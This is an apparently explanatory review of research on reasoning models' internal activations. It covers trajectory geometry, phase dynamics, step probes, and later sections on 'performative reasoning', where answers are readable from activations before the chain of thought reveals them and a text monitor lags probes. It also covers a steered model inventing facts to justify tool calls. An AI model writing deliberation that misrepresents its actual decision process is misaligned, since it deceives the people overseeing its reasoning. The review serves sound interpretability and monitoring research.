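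Without the correction, the median correlation for the reasoning models in programming was −0.73, so harder problems appeared to have much less direct paths. With the correction it was +0.41. The sign also changed for the reasoning models in the other two subjects, though the result in mathematics was close to zero. These are the corrected medians:

| Problems | Reasoning models | Baselines |
|---|---|---|
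| Programming | +0.41 | −0.04 |
| Mathematics | +0.05 | −0.11 |
| Satisfiability | +0.26 | +0.24 |

Length distorts other measures of shape too. In programming, the reasoning models' median correlation between difficulty and the number of dimensions needed to capture 90% of a path's variance fell from +0.65 to +0.18 after the correction for length. Studies that compare the paths of long and short traces without such a correction are hard to interpret.

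### What separates the models in programming

The gap between reasoning models and baselines is large only in programming, and how to interpret it depends partly on how the models in each pair are related. In only one of the six pairs, Phi-4-Reasoning and Phi-4, was the reasoning model trained directly from its baseline. In four pairs, both models started from the same base model, but one went through reasoning training and the other through instruction tuning. In the remaining pair, R1-Distill-Qwen-7B derives from Qwen2.5-Math-7B, but its baseline, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, does not.

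This mismatch doesn't seem to explain the result. In programming, R1-Distill-Qwen-7B had a corrected correlation of +0.48, close to the +0.40 of R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, whose baseline is a true sibling. Some comparisons are much looser. *Spatiotemporal Hidden-State Dynamics as a Signature of Internal Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) compares Qwen3-0.6B with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. These models come from different developers, and one is about 13 times the size of the other, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of reasoning training.

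A more serious problem is that the reasoning models were far better at the programming tasks. Their abilities on the calibrated scale were 2.3 to 3.9 units higher than those of their baselines. Even at the smallest difference, the reasoning model has a 91% chance of solving a problem that its baseline has a 50% chance of solving. In mathematics, by contrast, the baseline scored slightly higher than the reasoning model in all four Qwen pairs. Programming was therefore the subject in which both the models' abilities and their paths differed most.

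Gjølbye and colleagues repeated the analysis separately for correct and incorrect attempts and report that the gap in programming persists in both. But it is much smaller for incorrect attempts:

| Programming attempts | Reasoning models | Baselines |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | +0.40 | −0.11 |
| Incorrect | +0.10 | 0.00 |

Much of the difference may therefore arise because paths are more direct when a model is making progress toward a solution. Reasoning training could still be the cause, since it may have enabled the models to solve the problems. In that case, more direct paths would reflect success rather than a distinctive way of reasoning.

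The result also depends on the form of the correction. The regression assumes that directness falls linearly with log N, but it wouldn't for the random walk or for a path in a limited region. Replacing log N with 1/√N barely changed the ranking of the models. Taking logarithms of both directness and length gave a ranking unrelated to the original (a correlation of −0.003), and comparing problems within bands of similar length roughly reversed the original ranking (−0.62).

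The paper reports that the gap between reasoning models and baselines remains under all four methods, though its size varies. If these correlations cover the 11 models in programming, the two groups must overlap under at least one method, because two rankings that both put all six reasoning models above all five baselines would have a correlation of at least 0.5.

They propose the variability of a path's curvature as a more robust measure. A circle runs through any three points that aren't on a straight line, and the curvature there is 1 divided by the circle's radius. For the path with steps of 3 and 4, the radius is 2.5 and the curvature is 0.4. In programming, harder problems had more even curvature in the reasoning models, with a median corrected correlation of −0.52, while the baselines were near zero. The ranking of the models on this measure is fairly stable, but the size of the effect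 depends on which of the four corrections is used, with medians of −0.50, −0.46, −0.25 and −0.02. The −0.02 appears to come from the comparison within length bands, which makes the weakest assumptions about how length matters.

Better internal information about difficulty doesn't explain the gap in programming, because linear probes on the problem's last token predicted difficulty about equally well in both groups. The researchers also added the direction that encodes difficulty to the hidden states of R1-Distill-Qwen-7B while it reasoned. This changed the link between difficulty and directness no more than adding random directions did.

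That test could have detected only a large effect. Three of its runs used a steering strength of zero, which leaves the model unchanged, and their correlations were 0.53, 0.37 and 0.32. Chance alone can therefore move the measure by about 0.2 in this set-up, which is more than the 0.16 gap in mathematics, although the main analysis may be less noisy.

The study traced each model's hidden states over text that model had generated, and the texts differed in kind as well as length. A reasoning model's path covers its whole thinking block, while a baseline's covers only the text before its first block of code, which was typically the first 38% of the output for Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct. Three small language models labelled each sentence by its function. In the four R1 distillations, sentences that changed strategy or expressed doubt, which can alter a path by themselves, accounted statistically for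 most or all of the link between difficulty and corrected directness.

### A path made of recurring phases

Harrasse and colleagues describe the path differently, as a sequence of a few recurring phases. They took the hidden state at the last token of each sentence and compressed it into a short vector z with a small encoder, trained so that neighbouring sentences get similar vectors. They then fitted a switching dynamical system, which has two parts:

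P(next phase is j | current phase is i) = T(i, j)

next z = A(s) · z + b(s) + noise, where s is the current phase.

The table T gives the probability of each change of phase. Each phase has its own matrix A and vector b, which predict the path's next position from its current one. For example, suppose z is a single number and the rule is 0.5z + 1 in phase 1 and 0.5z − 1 in phase 2. The path then moves towards 2 in phase 1 and towards −2 in phase 2. A path that starts at 0 in phase 1 goes to 1, 1.5 and 1.75. If it then switches to phase 2, it goes to −0.13 and −1.06. The fitting procedure estimates the phases and their rules from the positions alone.

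This study has better baselines than the study of directness. It compares three DeepSeek-R1 distillations with the base models they came from, and QwQ-32B with Qwen2.5-32B. The researchers used four sets of questions, three in mathematics and one covering many academic subjects, and measured three main properties:

- phases in use, which counts the phases but gives less weight to rare ones
- persistence, the share of sentences after which the phase stays the same
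- transition structure, the average distance between the rows of T and a row in which every phase is equally likely

The table gives averages over the four sets, with the base model before the arrow and the reasoning model after it:

| Pair | Phases in use | Persistence | Transition structure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-8B | 4.60 → 4.65 | 0.70 → 0.82 | 0.48 → 0.60 |
| Qwen-1.5B | 2.60 → 5.30 | 0.78 → 0.79 | 0.39 → 0.61 |
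| Qwen-14B | 3.00 → 5.80 | 0.78 → 0.77 | 0.43 → 0.58 |
| Qwen-32B and QwQ-32B | 5.25 → 5.59 | 0.74 → 0.79 | 0.55 → 0.60 |

Transition structure rises in all four pairs, and Harrasse and colleagues treat this as their most consistent finding. But it adds almost nothing to the other two columns. Suppose there are four phases, and each has a 0.7 chance of continuing and a 0.1 chance of giving way to each of the others. The distance from an equal row (0.25 for each phase) is then

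½ · (0.45 + 0.15 + 0.15 + 0.15) = 0.45,

which is simply 0.7 − 1/4. Whenever staying is the only likely transition, transition structure equals persistence minus 1 divided by the number of phases. This formula reproduces all eight values in the table to within 0.02. For Qwen-14B, the whole increase comes from the larger number of phases.

The number of phases may in turn depend on how much the model wrote. The researchers chose it by minimising the Bayesian information criterion:

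BIC = −2 · log-likelihood + parameters · log(number of sentences).

Doubling the number of sentences of the same kind doubles how much an extra phase improves the fit term, but raises the penalty per parameter by only log 2. Longer traces therefore justify more phases even if their dynamics are the same. The reported controls cover correctness, sentence order, the encoder and the prior assumptions of the fit, but none matches the traces for length.

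### Whether the phases are persistent

*Reasoning Fine-Tuning Induces Persistent Latent Policy States* gives mixed evidence for the persistence claimed in its title. In the main comparison, persistence rises clearly in two model pairs, hardly changes in Qwen-1.5B and falls slightly in Qwen-14B. It falls in 4 of the 16 combinations of model pair and question set.

A better comparison fixes the number of phases, because dividing a path into more phases creates more boundaries to cross. With five phases for every model, persistence rose in all 12 combinations tested. It also rose when the researchers used only GSM8K problems that both the base and reasoning models had solved. On those problems, the average phase lasted 2.9 sentences in the 14-billion-parameter base model and 8.7 in the reasoning model.

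This does support the title, but persistence is measured per sentence, and reasoning models write many more sentences. For example, a base model might solve a problem in 10 sentences and spend 3 of them setting up an equation, while a reasoning model takes 50 and spends 15 on the same task. The phase takes up 30% of both solutions, but its persistence is about 0.67 in the base model (1 − 1/3) and 0.93 in the reasoning model (1 − 1/15). Measuring duration as a share of the whole trace would avoid this problem.

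Harrasse and colleagues also fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B themselves, which gives the cleanest comparison of a model before and after training. They used 100,000 traces from DeepSeek-R1 and trained only a small set of added weights. In the first quarter of training, the number of phases in use rose from 5 to 6 on GSM8K and from 2 to 9 on MATH-500. Persistence fell during training. They suggest that increasing it might require longer training or updating all the weights, but this has not yet been tested.

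Other numbers in the paper fit poorly with the claim that reasoning training makes the dynamics more organised. In every model, a rule that could switch between phases predicted the next state better than a single rule for the whole path. But on GSM8K and MATH-500, the improvement was larger in the base model for all three pairs listed. R² rose by 0.06 to 0.12 in the base models and by 0.04 to 0.06 in the reasoning models. The fitted systems also predicted base-model paths better overall. On GSM8K and SVAMP, another set of school word problems, R² was 0.45 to 0.65 for base models and 0.24 to 0.48 for reasoning models.

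When the researchers shuffled the sentences of each trace before fitting, switching between phases predicted worse than using a single rule. This happened in both base and reasoning models, so it shows that the paths in both have a structure that depends on sentence order, but not that training created that structure.

### Changing the description and changing the model

Harrasse and colleagues present two tests as causal interventions, but only one intervenes on a language model. In the other, the state-swap test, they randomly reassigned the fitted rules among the phases, so that the rule for checking a result might now predict what happens during a calculation. Predictions became much worse, which shows that the rules differ and that each fits its own phase. They didn't change anything in the language model as it ran, so the test can't show that the model uses the phases.

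The transplant changes a base model's hidden state while it writes an answer. Every 20 tokens, the researchers compressed the current state with the reasoning model's encoder and found the nearest phase. They then looked up the most likely next phase in the reasoning model's table and pushed the base model's hidden state in the corresponding direction. Since persistence is usually around 0.8, the most likely next phase is normally the current one, so the procedure would mostly reinforce what the base model was already doing.

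The researchers used problems that the base model had failed in all eight attempts. With the transplant, the two tested models solved between 22% and 60% of these problems at least once in eight new attempts, depending on the model and the question set. The paper compares these figures with a baseline of zero, which is zero only because of how the researchers chose the problems. A model with a 10% chance of solving a problem on each attempt will fail all eight attempts 43% of the time, and it has a 57% chance of solving the problem at least once in eight more attempts without any intervention.

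A fair baseline would therefore be a second set of eight attempts by the unchanged model. A further control would push that model's states in random directions. The paper reports neither. The transplant may well have helped, particularly where it reached 60%, but its effect could be much smaller than it appears in the results table.

In another experiment, Harrasse and colleagues used the system fitted to the base model to predict the reasoning model's paths, and vice versa. Most of the predictive power carried over. On the reasoning model's paths, the base model's system had an R² that was on average 25% lower than that of the reasoning model's own system. In the other direction, the loss was 17%. The researchers conclude that training reorganises a scaffold that the base model already has, although elsewhere in the paper they write that the structure is not inherited from pretraining.

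### Ordered steps in the base model

Sun, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Reasoning as Trajectories*, found much stronger continuity. They studied the base, instruction-tuned and R1-distilled versions of Llama-3.1-8B, and prompted all three to begin the steps of a solution with "Step 1", "Step 2" and so on. They saved the hidden state at the token just before each of these markers and the final-answer marker. For each step, they then trained a linear probe to distinguish its states from those of all other steps.

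The probes worked well in every model, including the base model. They recognised Step 1 with over 99% accuracy at all layers. Later steps were harder to recognise in the early layers. For Step 5, accuracy was between 58% and 77% at the lowest layer and exceeded 90% only after layer 6. With shuffled labels, accuracy averaged 59%. Each step therefore has its own region of hidden-state space, which the paper calls a step-specific subspace.

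A probe fitted to one model also worked on the others, usually with more than 90% accuracy, so the regions are in similar places in all three models. Reasoning training did not create these regions or the backtracking direction found in the same base model.

It is less certain what the regions encode. The model is about to write the number of the next step, and earlier numbers are visible in the text, so the probes may only be detecting the step number. Sun and colleagues argue that the probes detect progress through the problem. When they removed the formatting instructions, probes fitted to the formatted solutions still reached 83% to 93%, even though the hidden states were quite different. The probes also worked on answers that the model had divided into paragraphs or lists instead of numbered steps. This rules out a simple response to the word "Step", but a count of paragraphs or information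 about position in the text could also explain these results.

The main difference Sun and colleagues attribute to reasoning training is at the end of the solution. At layer 0, the probe recognised the state before the answer marker with over 99% accuracy in the distilled model, 93% in the base model and 80% in the instruction-tuned model. They describe this as faster convergence towards the end, where "faster" means at an earlier layer, not after fewer written steps.

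A difference at layer 0 is weak evidence of changed reasoning, because a state at that depth mostly reflects the current token and little or no context. The distilled model may end its solutions with a more distinctive token, such as a particular line break. The instruction-tuned model also scored lower than the base model, so the order of the three models may depend more on how they format their solutions than on how much reasoning training they had.

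The end region seems to influence when a model stops. In the instruction-tuned model, adding the average difference between the end states and the step states shortened the reasoning, and subtracting it lengthened the reasoning. Moderate adjustments had little effect on accuracy, while strong ones made the model repeat itself in loops. The reported test covers only the instruction-tuned model, so it doesn't show whether reasoning training changed the region's role.

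Sun and colleagues tested Llama-3.1-8B and its distilled version, as did Harrasse and colleagues, and the two studies' results for this pair are easier to reconcile than their conclusions. Harrasse and colleagues found almost the same number of phases in the two models, 4.60 and 4.65, which is consistent with the idea that training adds no new stages. The large increases came from the smaller Qwen pairs, which Sun and colleagues did not study. The two studies also used different prompts. Sun and colleagues made all models write in the same format, which removed some of the differences between the models' texts, and the remaining differences between the models' hidden states were small.

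### Paths to right and wrong answers

If a path's shape reflects the quality of the reasoning, it should differ between correct and incorrect solutions. In the instruction-tuned Llama model, Sun and colleagues found no reliable difference early on. The average distance from Step 1 to Step 2 was 170 for both kinds of solution. From the last step to the answer marker, it was 115 for correct solutions and 102 for incorrect ones. A classifier that used late hidden states and movements predicted whether the answer would be correct with an AUC of up to 0.87, compared with about 0.63 using early ones.

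The same classifier reached only 0.60 on GSM8K solutions written without the prescribed format. Because the questions were of the same kind, much of what the classifier had learned must have been specific to the format.

Such a classifier can also succeed by recognising easy questions instead of good reasoning. He, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Reasoning Paths as Phase-Structured Trajectories*, separated these possibilities by sampling 32 solutions to each question and comparing only right and wrong solutions to the same one. They tested four models with probes that predict the final result from the states along the path:

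| Questions | AUC across questions | AUC within one question |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 0.68 | 0.55 |
| MATH | 0.66 | 0.51 |
| Logic puzzles | 0.72 | 0.52 |

Within a single question, the probes did little better than chance, so they had mostly learned about the questions. The exception was R1-Distill-Llama-8B on GSM8K, where the probes scored 0.63 across questions and 0.62 within them. Because the probes used states from the whole path, this result doesn't directly refute the late signal that Sun and colleagues found, but their analysis needs the same within-question control.

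He and colleagues also object to comparing steps by number, since Step 2 may set up the problem in one solution and contain the main calculation in another. They assign each step to a phase according to how far through the solution it comes. With five phases, the middle step of a three-step solution and the middle step of a nine-step solution both belong to phase 3. This makes solutions of different lengths more comparable, but it assumes that similar work occurs at similar relative points in each solution. A long trace with the answer halfway through and only checking after that would not meet this assumption.

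### When the measurement takes place

The studies sample the path at different moments: every tenth token, the end of each sentence, or the token before a new step. *Emergent Manifold Separability during Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Chun, Polo and Chung, 2026) shows why this choice can matter. In the main task, the model evaluated nested expressions such as ((True and False) or (True xor True)), with up to 31 operations. It solved the operations one at a time in a fixed format, so the researchers could align 256 solutions at the same point of each operation.

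They measured how easily the states of problems where an operation gives True can be separated from those where it gives False. A high-dimensional space makes almost any 256 points separable, so they asked how many randomly chosen dimensions are enough on average. If that number is N*, then

capacity = 2 / N*.

Random labels on 256 problems would need 128 dimensions on average, which gives a capacity of about 0.016. If 10 dimensions are enough, the capacity is 0.2.

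In the reasoning model Ministral 3 8B, the capacity for an operation rose sharply just before the model wrote the operation's result, then fell almost to the random level. It rose again, less strongly, when a later operation depended on that result. A linear probe could still decode the result with over 90% accuracy while the model solved the next two operations, so the states kept the information even though they were no longer arranged around it.

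Chun and colleagues also tested whether the second rise only prepares the model to write the earlier result again. They made the model write asterisks where it would normally restate the values it was combining, and the capacity for those values still rose. This suggests that the rise accompanies a calculation and not just the writing of a word. It doesn't show that the model retained the values internally, because the model could look them up in its earlier text.

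Because the rise is so short, two models that perform the same calculation can appear to have different geometry if their states are compared at the ends of sentences. Suppose one writes "so the result is True" and the other writes "True, because both inputs are true". A measurement at the last token comes just after the peak in the first model but several tokens after it in the second. Aligning states by what the model is calculating avoids this problem, but it requires tasks with known intermediate results.

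Chun and colleagues also found brief separability in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, which has had ordinary instruction tuning but no training on long reasoning traces. Brief separability therefore doesn't seem to depend on that kind of training, though they did not compare models before and after it.

### Different text with the same weights

None of the comparisons between models in this group gave both models identical text, so the differences could come from what the models wrote. Text can move a path without any change in the weights. In *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* (2026), the researchers inserted the cue "Okay" at the start of one of the first six paragraphs of a base model's answer. For the hidden states that followed, they found the ten nearest neighbours among states from the model's training documents and counted how many came from reasoning traces. At every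 position tested, the cue initially moved the states towards those traces.

The shift did not always last, and the model reasoned successfully only when it lasted. Another opening, "Problem", moved the states towards a group of documents about reasoning, but the model then solved just 6.3% of the problems on the first attempt. A path can therefore resemble a reasoning model's without leading to an answer, so it is risky to treat a more "reasoning-like" path as a sign of better reasoning.

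This objection is weakest against the order of steps that Sun and colleagues found in the base model. Their probes transferred between models even though each model had written its own solutions, and differences in text should have made transfer harder. The objection is stronger against the increases in persistence and corrected directness, because longer deliberation, shorter sentences and more changes of strategy could produce both. When Zhang and colleagues gave one model text written by others, probe accuracy depended mostly on the text, and the shape of the model's path might also depend on it.

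Running a reasoning model's traces through its base model and recomputing directness would show how much of the gap in directness on programming remains when both models process the same text. Directness would suit this test because it depends only on distances, so it is unaffected by any rotation of the hidden states between models. Gjølbye and colleagues have published their traces and the recorded states, about 3 terabytes in all.

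## Answers readable from activations before the text reveals them

A model might settle on option B in its first paragraph and still write three pages of deliberation. *Reasoning Theater* (Boppana, Ma and colleagues, 2026) calls this performative reasoning, meaning text that reads as deliberation although the model's internal states already strongly favour one answer. The paper looks for it in two large reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 (671 billion parameters) and GPT-OSS 120B, by testing how early in a trace one can predict the model's final answer.

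The experiments used two sets of four-option multiple-choice questions. MMLU-Redux is a corrected version of MMLU, a broad exam-style benchmark that mostly tests recall. GPQA-Diamond has 198 graduate-level science questions that usually take several steps of reasoning.

### Three ways to read an unfinished trace

The researchers cut each trace at many points and predicted the model's final letter, right or wrong, in three ways:

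- An attention probe reads the hidden states of one layer at every token up to the cut.
- Forced answering ends the reasoning at the cut, starts the answer on the model's behalf and compares the probabilities the model gives to the four letters.
- A monitor, the language model Gemini 2.5 Flash, reads only the text and names the option the model seems to be heading for, or answers "N/A" if the text doesn't show one.

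A linear probe, which reads a single token, averaged 31.9% accuracy over all positions on MMLU with DeepSeek-R1, barely above the 28% expected from guessing. The attention probe averaged 88.0%. The linear probe probably did poorly because the model doesn't encode its answer at every token. A token at the end of a comparison may contain a lot of information about the answer, while a comma in the middle of a paragraph may contain none.

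The attention probe learns how much weight to give each token. In its simplest form, it scores each token's hidden state h(t) as q · h(t), where q is a fitted vector, turns the scores into weights with the softmax function, and averages the states using these weights. If three tokens score 0, 0 and 3, the third gets 91% of the weight. A linear classifier then turns the average into four probabilities. The researchers trained one probe per layer on randomly shortened traces, so that it would work at any point in a trace, and reported the best layer.

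This extra freedom makes baselines more important. Boppana and colleagues trained the same probe on random labels, and it scored 28.2%. This control can't rule out that the probe is solving the questions itself, although they take it as evidence against that. Each question has its own random label, so the probe can't learn anything that would help with new questions, and even a very powerful probe would score at chance. The results by layer are better evidence. In DeepSeek-R1, probes work only from about layer 20 onwards, so the information in the lowest layers is not enough. In GPT-OSS, however, probes on the first few layers also had some success.

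### The performativity rate

To compare tasks, Boppana and colleagues measured how quickly each method improves as it receives more of the trace. They smoothed the accuracy curves, took their slopes in each 5% stretch of the trace and averaged the differences. If the curves are straight lines, this comes to

performativity rate = |gain in probe accuracy − gain in monitor accuracy|,

where both gains are over the whole trace. Some invented cases show how it behaves:

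| Invented case | Probe accuracy, start to end | Monitor accuracy, start to end | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer readable from the start | 75% → 95% | 25% → 95% | 0.50 |
| Answer forms along with the text | 40% → 80% | 35% → 74% | 0.01 |
| Monitor always 30 points behind | 60% → 90% | 30% → 60% | 0.00 |

In the top row, the text gradually reveals an answer that the probe could mostly read already. The bottom row shows a weakness of the measure. The rate is zero even though the monitor stays far behind the probe throughout, because the rate compares gains in accuracy and ignores a constant gap. When both methods end at the same accuracy, the rate equals the probe's lead at the start.

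These are the measured rates, with forced answering as a second comparison:

| Model and questions | Probe and monitor | Forced answer and monitor |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, MMLU | 0.417 | 0.505 |
| DeepSeek-R1, GPQA-Diamond | 0.012 | 0.010 |
| GPT-OSS, MMLU | 0.435 | 0.334 |
| GPT-OSS, GPQA-Diamond | 0.227 | 0.185 |

Boppana and colleagues conclude that easy questions produce performative reasoning and hard ones genuine reasoning. The contrast is very clear for DeepSeek-R1 but less so for GPT-OSS, whose rate of 0.227 on GPQA-Diamond is far from zero and more than half its rate on MMLU. The researchers trained the probes on MMLU and applied them unchanged to GPQA-Diamond, where the GPT-OSS probe averaged only 50.7%. But a weak probe can't fully explain the result, because forced answering gives a similar one without a probe.

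The monitor's instructions probably widen the gap. Under them, the monitor must not solve the question itself and should answer "N/A" rather than guess early, whereas the probe always picks a letter. A strong model answers most MMLU questions correctly, so a monitor allowed to solve them could often predict the final letter before reading any of the trace. The rate therefore measures what the text reveals, which is what matters to someone relying on the text, but it is a less direct measure of whether the model has finished thinking.

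### Model size and changes of mind

On MMLU, the answer was readable earlier in larger models. The best probes averaged 55% accuracy for the 1.5-billion-parameter distilled version of DeepSeek-R1, 64% for the 7-billion version, 72% for 14 billion, 73% for 32 billion and 88% for the full model. In the smallest model, accuracy started near chance and rose sharply only in the second half of the trace. A larger model stores more facts, so it can answer the same question with less written reasoning.

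The models in this comparison differ in more than size. The full DeepSeek-R1 has a different architecture and went through reinforcement learning, while the distilled models were trained only to imitate its text. In the 14- and 32-billion-parameter models, the probes also failed at many layers, perhaps because their training was unstable.

If a model already knows its answer and is only pretending to work it out, its expressions of doubt should be pretence too. Boppana and colleagues had Gemini label each paragraph in which DeepSeek-R1 backtracked, reconsidered or had a sudden realisation. In the 215 of 522 MMLU traces where the probe's confidence stayed at or above 90% throughout, there were 0.020 such moments per paragraph, compared with 0.045 in the other traces. For GPT-OSS, the rates were 0.053 and 0.096.

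By the paper's numbers, these changes of course are about twice as common in traces with large shifts in the probe's confidence as in traces where the probe is confident throughout. A 50-paragraph trace would contain a little over two on average in the first case and one in the second. According to the abstract, however, they occur almost exclusively in traces with large shifts.

Within a trace, the timing of reconsideration matches shifts in the probe's confidence even less consistently. On MMLU, DeepSeek-R1 was about twice as likely to reconsider within ten paragraphs of a 20-point confidence shift as at other times, but this did not hold on GPQA-Diamond. The results for GPT-OSS varied with the dataset, window and threshold. The steering experiments that controlled backtracking through a confidence direction are stronger evidence that confidence and backtracking are linked.

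### Stopping early

The researchers also used the probe to end the reasoning early. They stopped each trace once the probe's confidence in one option passed a threshold, and used the probe's choice as the answer. According to the abstract, this cut token use by up to 80% on MMLU and 30% on GPQA-Diamond at similar accuracy. In the detailed results for DeepSeek-R1, the reduction was 68% on MMLU with a 95% threshold and 50% on GPQA-Diamond with an 80% threshold. Both settings kept 97% of the model's original performance, so a score of 90% would drop to about 87%.

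Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, found a similar pattern in several families of reasoning models. They measured the answer's probability after each step, and it often jumped to a stable high value in a single step, well before the reasoning ended. Ending the reasoning at that point shortened traces by up to 55% with little effect on accuracy.

These savings show that much of the text was unnecessary for someone with a trained probe. The model may have no comparable signal for when to stop, and its training may not have given it a reason to. Boppana and colleagues argue that a reward for correct answers favours relevant text, but doesn't favour being brief or stating a conclusion as soon as the model has one. This is plausible, but they didn't test it by changing the reward.

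### Decisions about tools

Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026), in *Therefore I am. I Think*, looked for decisions that reasoning models make before they write any text. Each model received requests and a list of software tools, and had to decide whether to call one. A linear probe applied to the hidden state just before the first word of reasoning predicted the eventual choice. For Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B on two benchmarks, When2Call and BFCL, the probe's AUC was above 0.90 in all four combinations of model and benchmark, and above 0.95 in three.

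A single token was enough here, perhaps because there are only two possible choices and the probe always reads the same position. But the prompt already contains strong clues. For BFCL, the researchers combined requests that none of the tools fit with simple requests that one tool fits, so a probe that recognises a good fit would predict most choices. They report no classifier trained only on the words of the prompt. The probe also became less accurate about 5% of the way into the reasoning and recovered by the end. Its early and late predictions agreed in over 80% of cases, so the reasoning could still have changed a fair number of choices.

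To test causation, the researchers steered with the difference between the average states before "tool" and "no tool" choices. At the highest strengths, these shares of 100 choices per condition changed:

| Model and benchmark | Reasoning on: call removed | Reasoning on: call added | Reasoning off: call removed | Reasoning off: call added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, When2Call | 49% | 62% | 18% | 29% |
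| Qwen3-4B, BFCL | 26% | 53% | 20% | 27% |
| GLM-Z1-9B, When2Call | 11% | 21% | – | – |
| GLM-Z1-9B, BFCL | 58% | 79% | – | – |

Steering with an unrelated true-false direction changed none of the choices, so the effect is specific to the direction. However, the researchers added the vector both while the model read the prompt and while it wrote. The experiment therefore shows that the direction influences the choice, but not that the state before the first word determines it. Steering also worked better with reasoning switched on. This suggests that the reasoning does more than report an earlier decision, though longer outputs also meant that the vector was added more times.

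When steering changed the model's choice, its justification often changed too. Asked to play the song "Baby Shark" with only a volume control available, Qwen3-4B normally explained that it couldn't. Under steering, it reasoned that it should set the volume to 100. Two language models judged such cases, and on When2Call they agreed about 58 tool calls that steering had added for Qwen3-4B. In 53 of these, they judged that Qwen3-4B had invented facts, settings or user wishes.

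This result is less revealing than it sounds because the model had originally declined to call a tool, often for a good reason, so almost any argument for a call would have to make something up. When steering removed a call instead, the judges found no invented support in the 27 cases they agreed on for the same model and benchmark, and most of those traces showed longer hesitation. The experiment shows that a model can write a fluent argument for a choice caused by something other than that argument, but not how often this happens without steering.

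### A step-level count in nine models

*When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* covers more models and tasks but reads the hidden states with a cruder method. The researchers applied the logit lens after each step and counted the model as committed when the correct answer's token had a probability above 0.3. They then checked whether the correct answer had appeared in the text so far. Over nine models and seven benchmarks, the two signals agreed on 61.9% of steps. Among the mismatches the researchers classified, 58.0% were steps they call confabulated, in which the text continues while the probability hardly changes.

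The paper interprets these as steps written after the model has committed to an answer. But the definition requires only a mismatch and a flat probability, so it also includes steps where the text already contains the answer and the logit lens keeps giving it a low probability. The paper estimates that 85% of the steps that meet the definition come from traces where the model did not commit to an answer at least two steps before writing it. In a subset of 314 traces, the probability was high throughout, as the interpretation requires, but it is uncertain how far this holds for the rest.

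The logit lens may also detect an answer only when the model states it, even if the model worked it out earlier. In one example, Qwen2.5-14B derived a minimum value of 16 from an inequality while the lens gave that answer a probability of 0. In the next step, where the model stated the answer, the probability was 1.

The researchers also cut traces at a confabulated step and made the model answer. Accuracy was 7.8 points higher than when they cut the same traces at a random step. Part of this advantage comes from their choosing the step where the correct answer's probability was highest. The advantage over a cut one or two steps away was 2.8 points. It was about 8 points on logical ordering puzzles and essentially zero on competition mathematics and GPQA-Diamond, so the effect depends on the task, as in the results for DeepSeek-R1.

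### Arithmetic that happens as the model writes

Some tasks give the opposite result. Kudo, Aoki and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Faithfully and Iteratively Compute Answers During CoT*, used problems such as

A = 1 + B, B = 2 + 3; A = ?

Three worked examples in the prompt showed the models how to write out the solution (B = 5, then A = 1 + 5, then A = 6), and the models did so almost perfectly. All values were single digits. The researchers fitted a separate linear probe for each variable, token and layer, training on 10,000 problems and testing on 2,000. No sum appeared in both sets, so the probes couldn't memorise results.

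In Qwen2.5-7B, the best probe on the question text predicted A with 18% accuracy and B with 51%. Once the model was writing its steps, the best probes reached at least 97% for both. Across all nine models tested, accuracy for A was 18% to 26% before the written steps and at least 93% during them. B, which takes only one addition to compute, was partly readable beforehand in most models, with accuracy up to 67% in Qwen2.5-32B, but the final answer was not. Zhang and colleagues likewise found that hidden states before the reasoning predicted success on hard puzzles poorly.

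Activation patching supported the same conclusion. Replacing hidden states in the written steps with those from another problem often changed the final answer, while replacing states in the question rarely did. However, the written steps stayed in place during these tests, and they repeat the equations and state that B is 5, so the model didn't need to return to the question. The tests show that the model uses the steps once they are written, but not whether it had also worked out the answer earlier.

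The probing results are harder to dismiss, though they come from single-token probes, the type that failed on MMLU. An attention probe over the question might detect more. The models also had no training on long reasoning traces, and the prompt's examples prescribed every step, so "faithfully" in the title describes very orderly reasoning.

Sullivan and Koller report related evidence from small models that did have reasoning training. They gave each model growing portions of its own trace for a school mathematics problem and measured the probability it assigned to its final answer. For nearly all the models, including those trained by reinforcement learning, this probability kept rising as the trace approached its end. If the models had settled the answers at the start, the probability would have been high from the first portion.

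### A decision, a guess or the next word

A readable answer could also be a word that the model is about to write. A model that is weighing up Alice and Bob must prepare to write "Bob" just before it does, even if it will end up choosing Alice. Han, Kim and Jeon (2026), in *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*, separated the two by fitting one probe to the candidate about to appear and another to the final answer, at the same tokens. They used artificial puzzles and looked at the token just before the first mention of a wrong candidate:

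| Model | Next candidate (guessing) | Final answer (guessing) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 96.6% (23.4%) | 22.1% (18.6%) |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 86.7% (24.4%) | 24.0% (19.2%) |

The final answer became readable from the activations only when the model was about to write it. In Qwen3.5-4B, the answer could be read with 18% accuracy sixteen tokens before the conclusion named it, 39% four tokens before and 86% one token before. Probing only one token before could easily make it look as if the model had decided early, when it was preparing to write the next word.

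This doesn't account for the results on MMLU. Han and colleagues also ran an attention probe like Boppana and colleagues' on Qwen3-8B with reasoning on, and the final answer was much easier to read than the next letter. Before any option letter appeared in the trace, the probe beat a fixed guess by 40 points. On the 102 questions the model got wrong, the probe predicted the model's answer 80% of the time and the correct answer 12%, so it was reading the model's preference rather than solving the question independently.

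The same paper reports a failed attempt to reproduce early readability in DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B. A quarter of the way through the reasoning, the probe scored 29%, compared with 27% for always guessing the most common letter. However, the probe used only the last 64 tokens, so it would have missed anything stored further back.

An attention probe can still collect clues from distant tokens that the model never combines. Forced answering, which interrupts the model and makes it answer, guards against this because the model has to combine the clues itself. On MMLU, forced answering succeeded about as early as the probe, so unused clues probably don't explain most of the result. But the forced answer may be only a first guess, and even when it is right, further reasoning may be useful for checking it.

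In one trace from *Reasoning Theater*, the model is asked what a print statement outputs in Python 3. The probe reached about 90% confidence in the option that would be right for Python 2. At the 38th step, the model identified the difference between the versions, and both its text and the probe switched to another option. Stopping when the probe reached 90% would have produced the wrong answer. In another trace, about the term "New World Order", the probe was over 90% confident from the first step, and the model went through all four options three times without any change. Midway through, the probe's readings would have been similar in the two traces.

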